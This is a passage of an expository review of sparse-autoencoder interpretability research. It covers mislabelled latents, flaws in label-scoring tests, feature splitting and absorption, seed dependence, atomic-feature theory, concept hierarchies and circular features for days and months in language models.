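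The labels may also have been wrong, with the latents behaving consistently. The passage about nerve fibres is full of molecular biology, and the "brain sciences" latent might detect something narrower, such as popular writing about the mind. That would explain its low sensitivity, but anyone who trusted the label and used the latent as a filter would still miss most neuroscience. A filter built on a latent labelled "deception" could similarly miss most deception.

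### Coffee and coffins

The philosophers Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt repeated Anthropic's demonstrations on public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These SAEs have about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, and a language model wrote the latents' labels.

The researchers' first example fit its label well. This layer 18 latent, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The researchers wrote sentences in four categories, ranging from unrelated to coffee to directly about it, and the latent's activation rose with each category. When they amplified the latent, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

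A latent in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent therefore seems to detect the letters "coff". Texts about coffee are presumably much more common than texts about coffins, so its top examples would have given the labelling model little evidence of this. Similarly, a "Morocco" latent fired on "morsel" and "morals".

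*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes several other mismatches:

- A latent labelled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but did fire on "cup of poison". It responds mainly to what follows phrases such as "cup of".
- A latent labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings.
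- A "climate change" latent was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

The labels were also a poor guide to the differences between latents. Layer 18 alone had five coffee latents, with labels such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". The researchers chose a set of ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five latents responded to each set. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Some of the overlap could come from splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one latent into several.

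These are selected examples, and the researchers say they lacked the resources for a representative survey. The examples show that a plausible label can be badly wrong, but not how often. Testing labels on harder cases can reduce confusion between similar latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this by including texts on which the labelled latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active.

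### Labels in a structured language

The label "references to coffee" does not specify whether the latent responds to the drink, the word or some of the word's letters. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) proposed writing labels in a small formal language that would make this explicit. They looked through thousands of latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their labels and examples, and added elements to the language until it could describe all of them.

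| Element | What it matches | Example | Matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context | A pattern within a topic | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party" |

Elements can follow one another, so `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches a time followed by "p.m.". In this language, the label for the coffin latent might be `[:symbol coff:]`, which clearly does not refer to coffee. But a language model could only write that label if it had seen examples with "coffin" in them.

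On standard tests, the structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and usually shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two common methods that use ordinary English. They were also more consistent when a language model labelled the same latent repeatedly from different samples of text. The structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the other two methods. Consistent labels make it easier to notice when two latents do the same thing.

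Boggust and colleagues also gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 latents. For each label, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. On nine of the 12 latents, they did at least as well with structured labels as with ordinary ones. For example, the ordinary label for the "p.m." latent led one participant to write about the evening without including "p.m.". All 12 latents had accurate labels of both kinds, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

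A symbol is a definition by rule, because a program can check for an exact string, but a field still requires judgement. For example, the label `[:field musician:]` belongs to a latent that fires on famous names such as Taylor Swift, but it wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would also strongly activate the latent.

### How well automatic labels score

Researchers usually test automatic labels in one of three ways. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on each token, as in the 2023 work on neurons. In detection, it predicts which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label.

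van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured simulation and detection scores for latents from Pythia-160M on four collections of text. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recalculated fuzzing scores that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents from GPT-2 small.

| Test | Average score | Score by chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0 | van der Ben and colleagues |
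| Detection | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.5 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Fuzzing | 0.84 | 0.5 | Chen |

The averages leave out a lot of variation. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new samples from the same collection of text, the ten latents with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. For Pythia-160M, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. When one SAE appears to have more interpretable latents than another, the difference may therefore come from the sample of text.

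Chen found that a simple rule could beat the language models at fuzzing without using the label. In the stored tests, texts that activate the latent have 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others have 3.6. Within each test, all the texts that don't activate the latent have the same number of marked tokens. A rule that is given this number and answers "no" for every text with that many marks scores 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

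The simulation tests had a similar flaw. Neuronpedia's stored texts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those that activate the latent, the activation is highest on the ninth token. Always predicting activity only on that token gives a correlation of 0.732, higher than the average simulation scores for Pythia-160M.

The language models may not have used these patterns. Chen tested two models, and neither followed the number of marks. He rescored one of them after giving both kinds of text similar marks, and its score did not change. But if a rule that ignores the label can get a higher score, a high score is not good evidence for the label. Chen therefore also cut texts at random positions and had a commercial model simulate 49 latents. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between latents. The labels contain information about when the latents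 fire, but much less than the fuzzing scores suggest.

### Grouping latents by what they do to the output

All three tests judge a label by the inputs that activate the latent. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. A label based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly may describe an output feature poorly.

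The Arabic latent combines both roles, since it fires on Arabic script and makes more Arabic script likely. Its effect is also easy to predict because it belongs to a one-layer model, where it always changes the logits in the same direction, apart from some rescaling. In a deeper model, later layers process a latent's output, so it can affect the logits differently on different prompts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) propose grouping latents by how these changes vary. They remove a latent in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record the change in all the logits, $\Delta_i$, for each one. Their first measure is the average similarity between every pair of changes:

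$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k),$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts. If removing a latent always lowers the logit of "France" and nothing else, $C$ is 1. If removing a copying latent lowers only "apple" in one context, only "car" in another and only "chair" in a third, $C$ is 0. When $C$ is low, further measures check whether the changes still follow a simpler pattern, such as staying within a few dimensions.

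Researchers compared two groups of latents from Gemma 2 2B. "Value-like" latents help the model recall fixed information, in this case which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" latents are active on at least 90% of the prompts in a task, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule, that requires the model to use something in the prompt. No latent was in both groups.

The pointer-like latents clearly affect the model's performance. In one SAE, removing nine of them reduced accuracy on a lookup task from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But their effects mostly had no consistent direction. The researchers selected 239 pointer-like latents across four tasks and three SAEs, counting a latent once for each task in which it qualified. Only three had effects that all pointed roughly the same way, and another three had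 effects that stayed within a few dimensions.

Value-like latents had more orderly effects. Among those active in enough contexts to test, between 14% and 36% had some low-dimensional pattern, depending on the SAE, but only 25 of 10,632 had effects in a single direction. Amplifying a latent for France to make a model mention France may therefore also change the probabilities of other countries or languages, and the changes may differ between prompts.

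An accurate description of a latent's inputs can thus leave its effect unclear. For example, "active when the model is copying a word" may correctly describe a pointer-like latent, but the effect of removing the latent depends on the word. The new grouping is still far from a complete classification. Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one model, selected the latents through particular tasks, and found no clear pattern in the effects of most of the latents tested.

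## Split and absorbed latents: does the dictionary have fixed entries?

The entries in a model's dictionary depend on how many latents the researcher chooses, which makes the latents harder to label. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in one dictionary. A larger dictionary had three, which fired on letters, digits and encoded plain text respectively. Researchers call this splitting. It does little harm here, because the three latents together still cover base64.

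Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent stops firing on certain cases because a more specific latent fires there and also supplies the general information. The general latent seems to fit its label but has gaps, which may be one reason the brain sciences latent missed so much neuroscience.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured such gaps in *A is for Absorption* using a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the residual stream at that word, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. They then searched public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the latent most similar to each probe.

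They compared probes and latents by the F1 score, which combines precision $p$ (the quantity that Bricken and colleagues call specificity) and sensitivity $r$ as

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

A bird detector with 90% precision and 60% sensitivity would have an F1 score of 0.72. The first-letter latents did worse than the probes in every SAE. They tended to be precise but insensitive in SAEs with few active latents per token, and sensitive but imprecise in SAEs with many.

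Latent 6510 in layer 3 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that of 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for S over other letters. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that would normally be labelled as the word "short".

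The same SAEs contained ordinary splits, such as one latent for lower-case "l" and another for capital "L". Chanin and colleagues count a split when giving a probe one more latent to work with raises its F1 by more than 0.03. They count an absorption when the probe recognises the letter, all of the letter's own latents are inactive, and one other latent both points slightly along the probe (a cosine above 0.025) and has a much larger effect than any other when ablated. The absorption rate is then

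$$\frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe gets right}}.$$

They chose these thresholds by looking at the data. By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other models, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates the rate, because it leaves out cases in which the general latent fires weakly or several specific latents absorb the feature together.

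### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with four known features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature occur only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for the general feature now fired only when the specific feature was absent, and the direction of the specific feature's latent was the sum of both features.

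They also proved that this arrangement lowers the training loss. Call the general feature $g$ and the specific one $s$, each a vector of length 1, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both are present, the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific latent fires at 1 with the direction $s + \delta g$. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s,$$

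which is perfect for any $\delta$. But the average total activity, which the SAE's sparsity penalty tries to reduce, is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{g\text{ only}}.$$

In the artificial data, the two features occurred together 5% of the time and the general one occurred alone 20% of the time. Full absorption therefore reduces the activity from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof assumes that the specific latent's direction can grow longer as it absorbs more, which is not possible in most SAEs. With the length fixed at 1, absorption still reduces the activity, but only to about 0.27.

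The proof also assumes that features are always equally strong. Chanin and colleagues found what they call partial absorption when they varied the strength of the general feature a little. The general feature's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were present at full strength, and stopped firing when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75.

### Latents that decompose further

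The sparsity penalty can also merge features when neither implies the other. In Smith's example of three colours and three shapes, the dictionary can learn nine latents, one for each combination, instead of six, one for each colour and shape. No single latent then fires for everything blue.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to explain what they found in real SAEs. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no features are missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

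To test whether an SAE's dictionary is complete, "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" took latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents and added them one at a time to an SAE with 768. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already had a similar latent, so adding another counted the same information twice. The 657 latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. One of these, for "make sure", had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest counterpart. So the smaller SAE was missing information, though a large enough one might still be complete.

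To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" represented each of the 49,152 latents with about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, it represented a latent for Albert Einstein with entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

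This is good evidence that many latents share components, but weaker evidence that they consist of nothing else. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. Some of the components also look more like associations with a concept than parts of it. For instance, the meta-SAE decomposed the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

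### Different seeds, different latents

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their parameters. They used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner when matched by encoder directions as when matched by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

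SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents per SAE, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. One of these latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Anyone who trained only one SAE would miss many understandable latents like this.

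SAEs that use ReLU with a sparsity penalty shared more latents than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences, because allowing more active latents should reduce absorption, yet it also reduced the overlap. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a universal list of the features a model uses.

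### Pets, cats and dogs

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed list could exist even though SAEs keep producing different ones. They start from the assumption that a model builds every representation from a list of $M$ "atoms",

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is an atom's direction and its strength $z_i(x)$ is never negative. At most $K$ atoms are active at once, and the directions must be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the sum.

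Peng and colleagues prove that if the strengths also vary freely enough, no other dictionary can describe the representations exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries would need at least $2K$ active entries for some inputs. The nine coloured shapes are not a counterexample, because they need one active entry instead of two only when every colour and shape has the same fixed strength. If an object could be faintly blue but clearly square, a "blue square" latent that mixes the two equally could not reproduce it.

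In practice nobody knows $M$, and it is probably much larger than any SAE. The authors' main result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. If such a dictionary has $m$ entries, uses the right number of active latents and reconstructs nearly as well as possible, it approximately recovers every atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where the atoms are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. In other words, it recovers atoms that are common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$th atom falls as $1/i^2$, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms it is sure to contain, although simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share.

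The theory also has to explain splitting, and the authors use pets as an example. Suppose that "pet", "cat" and "dog" are atoms at right angles, and that every text about pets is about either a cat or a dog, equally often. With the coordinates in the order pet, cat, dog, a cat text is $(1, 1, 0)$ and a dog text is $(1, 0, 1)$. Ignoring the SAE's constant terms, the best latents for each size of dictionary are:

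| Latents available | Their directions | Active on a cat text | Reconstruction of the cat text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (0.82, 0.41, 0.41) | The only latent, at 1.22 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Two | (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71) | "Pet cat", at 1.41 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Three | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | "Pet" and "cat", at 1 each | (1, 1, 0) |

A single latent fires for all pets but reconstructs every animal as half cat and half dog. With two latents the reconstruction is perfect, but neither fires for pets in general, so the general latent has split. With three latents, the general latent reappears.

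With these exact texts, however, training does not favor three latents over two, because two already give a perfect reconstruction at a lower total strength. The third becomes useful when strengths vary. A text mainly about keeping pets that mentions a cat might be $(2, 1, 0)$. The "pet cat" latent can only reconstruct this as $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$, whereas separate latents for "pet" and "cat" reproduce it exactly if the SAE may use two latents at once. A limit on active latents can therefore cause splitting even in a large dictionary.

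Varying strengths also matter for absorption. Peng and colleagues assume that a specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. If a text has "pet" at 0.5 and "cat" at 1, a "cat" latent that had fully absorbed "pet" would add too much "pet", and the "pet" latent would have to fire at −0.5 to compensate. ReLU prevents this, so absorption makes the reconstruction worse. But the proof that absorption is advantageous uses two features of equal strength. Which assumption better fits language models is an empirical question.

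### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

- Common atoms should stay as the dictionary grows. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every one of five larger SAEs.
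- SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the figure was at most 15%.
- Large SAEs should have latents for both general and specific features. On known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the average F1 was highest at every level in one of the two largest SAEs.

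The latent that best detected words starting with "a" showed the pattern from the pet example. This was its sensitivity to words with four longer prefixes in SAEs for one of the models:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included some of the general "a" direction. But the larger SAEs also had more active latents, up to 128 compared with 32 in the smallest. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared, so tight sparsity may cause more of the splitting than a small dictionary does. Tight sparsity could also explain the merged latents in GPT-2, because the average number active on a token stayed between 35 and 44 as Leask and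 colleagues increased their SAEs from 768 to 98,304 latents.

These results are closer to those of the seed experiments than the two papers' titles suggest. The overlap was 26% to 59% between SAEs trained on different texts, and 30% and 42% between SAEs trained with different seeds, though the models and matching rules differ. Peng and colleagues emphasise how many latents match, while Paulo and Belrose emphasise how many don't. The seed experiments give mixed support to the idea that SAEs recover the most common features first. The latents that fired most often appeared in every SAE, but many unshared latents fired more often than the typical shared one.

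### When two latents count as the same

Both papers use a cosine of 0.7 as the threshold for matching directions, and the pet example shows a weakness of this threshold. The cosine between "pet", $(1, 0, 0)$, and "pet cat", $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, is 0.71, so the two directions would narrowly count as a match, even though the "pet cat" latent doesn't activate on any dog.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) answer with percentages instead of a yes or no. Researchers can compare latents by their directions, by when they fire or by their effect on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two comparisons can disagree completely. Two latents might never fire together even though their directions are identical, or always fire together even though their directions are perpendicular.

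A researcher therefore has to choose a kind of similarity first. If the choice is when the latents fire, the similarity between latent $j$ in one SAE and latent $k$ in another is

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(h_j h_k)}{\operatorname{rms}(h_j)\,\operatorname{rms}(h_k)},$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are their activations and rms is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared activation. The cost of matching the two latents is $2 - 2\rho_{jk}$, which is 0 if their activations are always proportional and 2 if they never fire together. Each latent also gets a weight equal to its share of its SAE's total squared activation. An algorithm then works out how to move all the weight from the latents of one SAE to those of the other at the lowest total cost, with a small adjustment that spreads the weight more evenly. The share of a latent's weight that goes to each counterpart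 is the degree to which they correspond.

Suppose a "pet" latent splits into "cat" and "dog", and cat texts account for 70% of its squared activation. Then 70% of the weight of "pet" goes to "cat" and 30% to "dog". The similarities are the square roots of these shares, 0.84 and 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.7, "cat" would count as the same feature as "pet" and "dog" would count as new. Absorption also divides the weight. If "short" accounted for 5% of the squared activation of a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent absorbed it, the "short" latent would get 5% of the weight and what remained of the general latent would get 95%.

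These clean percentages hold only when the comparison is limited to the latents involved. In a full dictionary, the weight can be divided among all the latents, so some may go to unrelated ones. The percentages also depend on the texts and on the size of the adjustment. The method adds a way to see where two dictionaries disagree. In experiments on language models, latents with little weight contributed substantially to the disagreement between larger dictionaries.

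### Do latents form sensible hierarchies?

If large SAEs contain both general and specific latents, the specific ones should fall under the general ones, as "robin" falls under "bird" for people. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in their largest SAE for one model. Some pairs formed chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined such hierarchies more systematically in SAEs trained on image representations. Most of their tests check requirements derived from research on taxonomies, rather than agreement with a human hierarchy. A child should be more specific than its parent, the children of one parent should resemble each other, and the parent should fire whenever a child does. They checked their measures of the first two requirements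 against ImageNet, an image collection with a hierarchy of categories.

One study linked latents by how often one fired when the other did. In an ordinary top-k SAE for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, about a third of the latents formed a hierarchy, and the parents were generally more abstract than their children. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels, except in a Matryoshka SAE, which had over 1,000 latents at the third level or deeper. During training, a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each image several times, first with a few active latents and then with more.

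Some of its groupings would make sense to most people. "Birds" included chickens, which included hens, roosters and eggs, though an egg is not a kind of chicken. "Birds" also included angels, presumably because of their wings. Another parent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which have little in common except the word "pool".

Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form of absorption, in which parent and child both fire but the parent fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. This resembles the partial absorption in the artificial data. The softer form persisted in the Matryoshka SAEs and in another design that builds a hierarchy into the SAE. In that second design, parents and children fired together reliably, but the children were usually no more specific than their parents.

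### Yellow shovels

Even if single latents are unstable, the set of latents active on a word might still follow its meaning. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active on the same word in "yellow shovel", perhaps with new ones for yellow. In artificial data, wide enough SAEs behaved this way.

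In language models, some latents that were active on a noun became inactive when adjectives were added. The researchers built 200 series of phrases, each with a noun and up to five adjectives for things like colour, size and condition. If 50 latents are active on "shovel" alone and 15 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss is 30%. Losses were typically between 20% and 60%, and grew as the researchers added adjectives.

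Absorption, where a more specific latent takes over from the general one, could explain some of this but is unlikely to be the main cause, because the losses were broadly similar in Matryoshka SAEs designed to reduce it. In the middle layers, around 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. Most of these were only just inactive on the noun, with encoder values near zero. The measure treats a latent that drops from barely active to barely inactive the same as one that drops from a high value, so it may exaggerate how much the representation changed.

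Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets with people's judgements of how typical members of a category are. They scored the similarity of two words, such as "bird" and "robin", as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. If the sets reflected human concepts, "bird" should score higher with "robin" than with "penguin". Within most categories, the scores barely correlated with the human rankings. The sets did separate broad categories, but no better than the model's raw activations did. A researcher who used overlapping latents to judge which examples are typical would therefore be measuring similarity for the model rather than typicality as people judge it.

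### A flawed method or no single list

All this could mean that models have a fixed list of features and SAEs are a flawed way to find it. It could also mean that there is no single correct list, so a better method would not find one either.

The artificial data had a correct list of four features, and the SAE got two of them wrong, which proves that the method has flaws. But this can't show that a language model has such a list. If a model does have one, the disagreements should shrink as training improves. SAEs with different seeds should increasingly find the same common latents, general latents should return after splitting, and the latents of large SAEs should stop decomposing into those of small ones. The return of the "a" latent and the greater overlap after longer training both fit this prediction.

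The lower overlap in larger dictionaries is weaker evidence against a fixed list than it seems. A larger dictionary has more room for rare features, which the recovery principle doesn't guarantee, so the share of matching latents can fall while their number rises. For example, 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000 latents, while 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000, though these figures come from different models. The fall in overlap when more latents are active is harder to explain, since under the atomic theory many of the problems come from having too few active latents. The theory could still be right if those SAEs already had more active latents than they needed.

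If there is no single list of features, SAEs should keep disagreeing however well researchers train them, and the competing dictionaries should be about equally good. The understandable latents that appear with only one seed suggest this. The best dictionary would then depend on the task, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes. For example, someone studying chemistry questions might want a latent for each element, while a single chemistry latent might be better for filtering out the whole subject.

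The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two, with a stable core of common features and a large remainder that depends on the training run. A sharper test would be to train SAEs with several seeds and sizes on a language model's residual stream, tuning the number of active latents for each size. Peng and colleagues have tested the theory only on embeddings, so they suggest residual streams as a natural next step.

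Some tasks don't depend on whether the dictionary has fixed entries. To detect words starting with S, a researcher can train a probe on labelled words, and Chanin and colleagues' probes did better than the latents in every SAE they tested. But researchers can only train a probe for a concept someone has already thought of, and they turned to SAEs largely to find concepts no one had thought of.

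## Days of the week and visual archetypes: features that are not single directions

Some features may not be single directions, although most arguments about dictionaries of latents assume that each entry is one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, proposed that a vision model represents its input as a position among landmark points called archetypes. The circles are defined by a rule, while the archetypes are closer to being defined by typical examples.

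### A rule for features with several dimensions

Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a genuine two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones side by side. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a point in a low-dimensional space to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

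- **Separable:** $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The authors' example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- **Mixture:** the points fall into two sets that don't overlap, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. Their example is dog breeds with one axis each, since a dog of one breed has a zero on every other axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A circle is irreducible. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ leaves only two possible values of $y$ for most values of $x$. Rotating the circle doesn't change this.

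Seven separate points on a circle, however, fail the exact rule. A line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the points, which makes the seven a mixture. Real activations are also too noisy to meet either condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how close a feature comes to each one. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$, and the minimum is over all rotations. A low value means that the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line (or its equivalent in more dimensions):

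$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and seven equally common dog breeds, six breeds have a value of zero along the seventh breed's axis, so the index is 6/7, or 86%. For seven days spaced evenly around a circle, no line passes close to more than two of them, so the index is 2/7, or 29%.

### Circles for days, months and years

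Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for such features. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE is more likely to learn many latents that each point at one part of the circle. With one latent for each day, neighbouring latents would have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The researchers therefore sorted the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results.

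Days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. These three clusters were picked out by eye. Ranking all the clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$ put days 9th, months 28th and years 15th, but another way of combining the two indices moved months to 105th. The rule has become a score without a threshold, and a cluster's rank depends on how the indices are combined.

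To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing.

They then changed the starting day inside the two larger models:

1. They trained a probe that maps the activations at "Monday" to a point on a circle, with the seven days at equal angles.
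2. They moved that point to the position of another day, such as Thursday.
3. They set everything else in the activations to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could affect the answer.

If the model relies on the circle, it should now answer "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday". In the early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about Thursday. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's logit exceeded the old one's by 2.58 on average. A probe restricted to the plane the SAE found gave a difference of 2.01. But the SAE's plane transferred better between layers. In layer 6, the probe trained on layer 8 had almost no effect, while the one based on the SAE gave a difference of 2.32.

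The researchers also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answers depended mostly on the point's angle, which is good evidence that the model uses the plane as a unit.

But the experiments change only the starting day, so they don't show how the model adds two days to it. It might rotate the day's position around the circle, as the small networks trained on modular addition seem to do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama instead uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as weekdays, months and hours. To find the day five days after Thursday, for instance, it might treat Thursday as 4, add 5 and map 9 to Tuesday. In that case, the model would use the circle to store the day but not to do the addition.

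### One feature or seven

Seven latents, one per day, could reconstruct the same activations, so it isn't obvious that the circle is a single feature. Olah discussed this in Anthropic's 2024 updates, where he revised his definition of a linear representation to require only addition and scaling. For features to combine by addition, the circle's plane should be almost at right angles to other features. For scaling to represent intensity, each point on the circle must lie on a ray from zero, so that the whole circle shrinks to a point as the feature fades. The circles in GPT-2 fit this description. Their radius varies with intensity, and Engels and colleagues say the overall shape is best thought of as a cone.

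Each ray has a fixed meaning, such as Tuesday, and behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. But there are infinitely many rays, and none is special. Olah suggested that continuity between the rays would be a reason to treat them as one feature. For example, if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the days has a meaning too.

Engels and colleagues ran a test like this on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases moved towards Sunday and the late ones towards Tuesday. This supports a continuous feature, though seven separate features would produce a similar result if two of them could be partly active at once.

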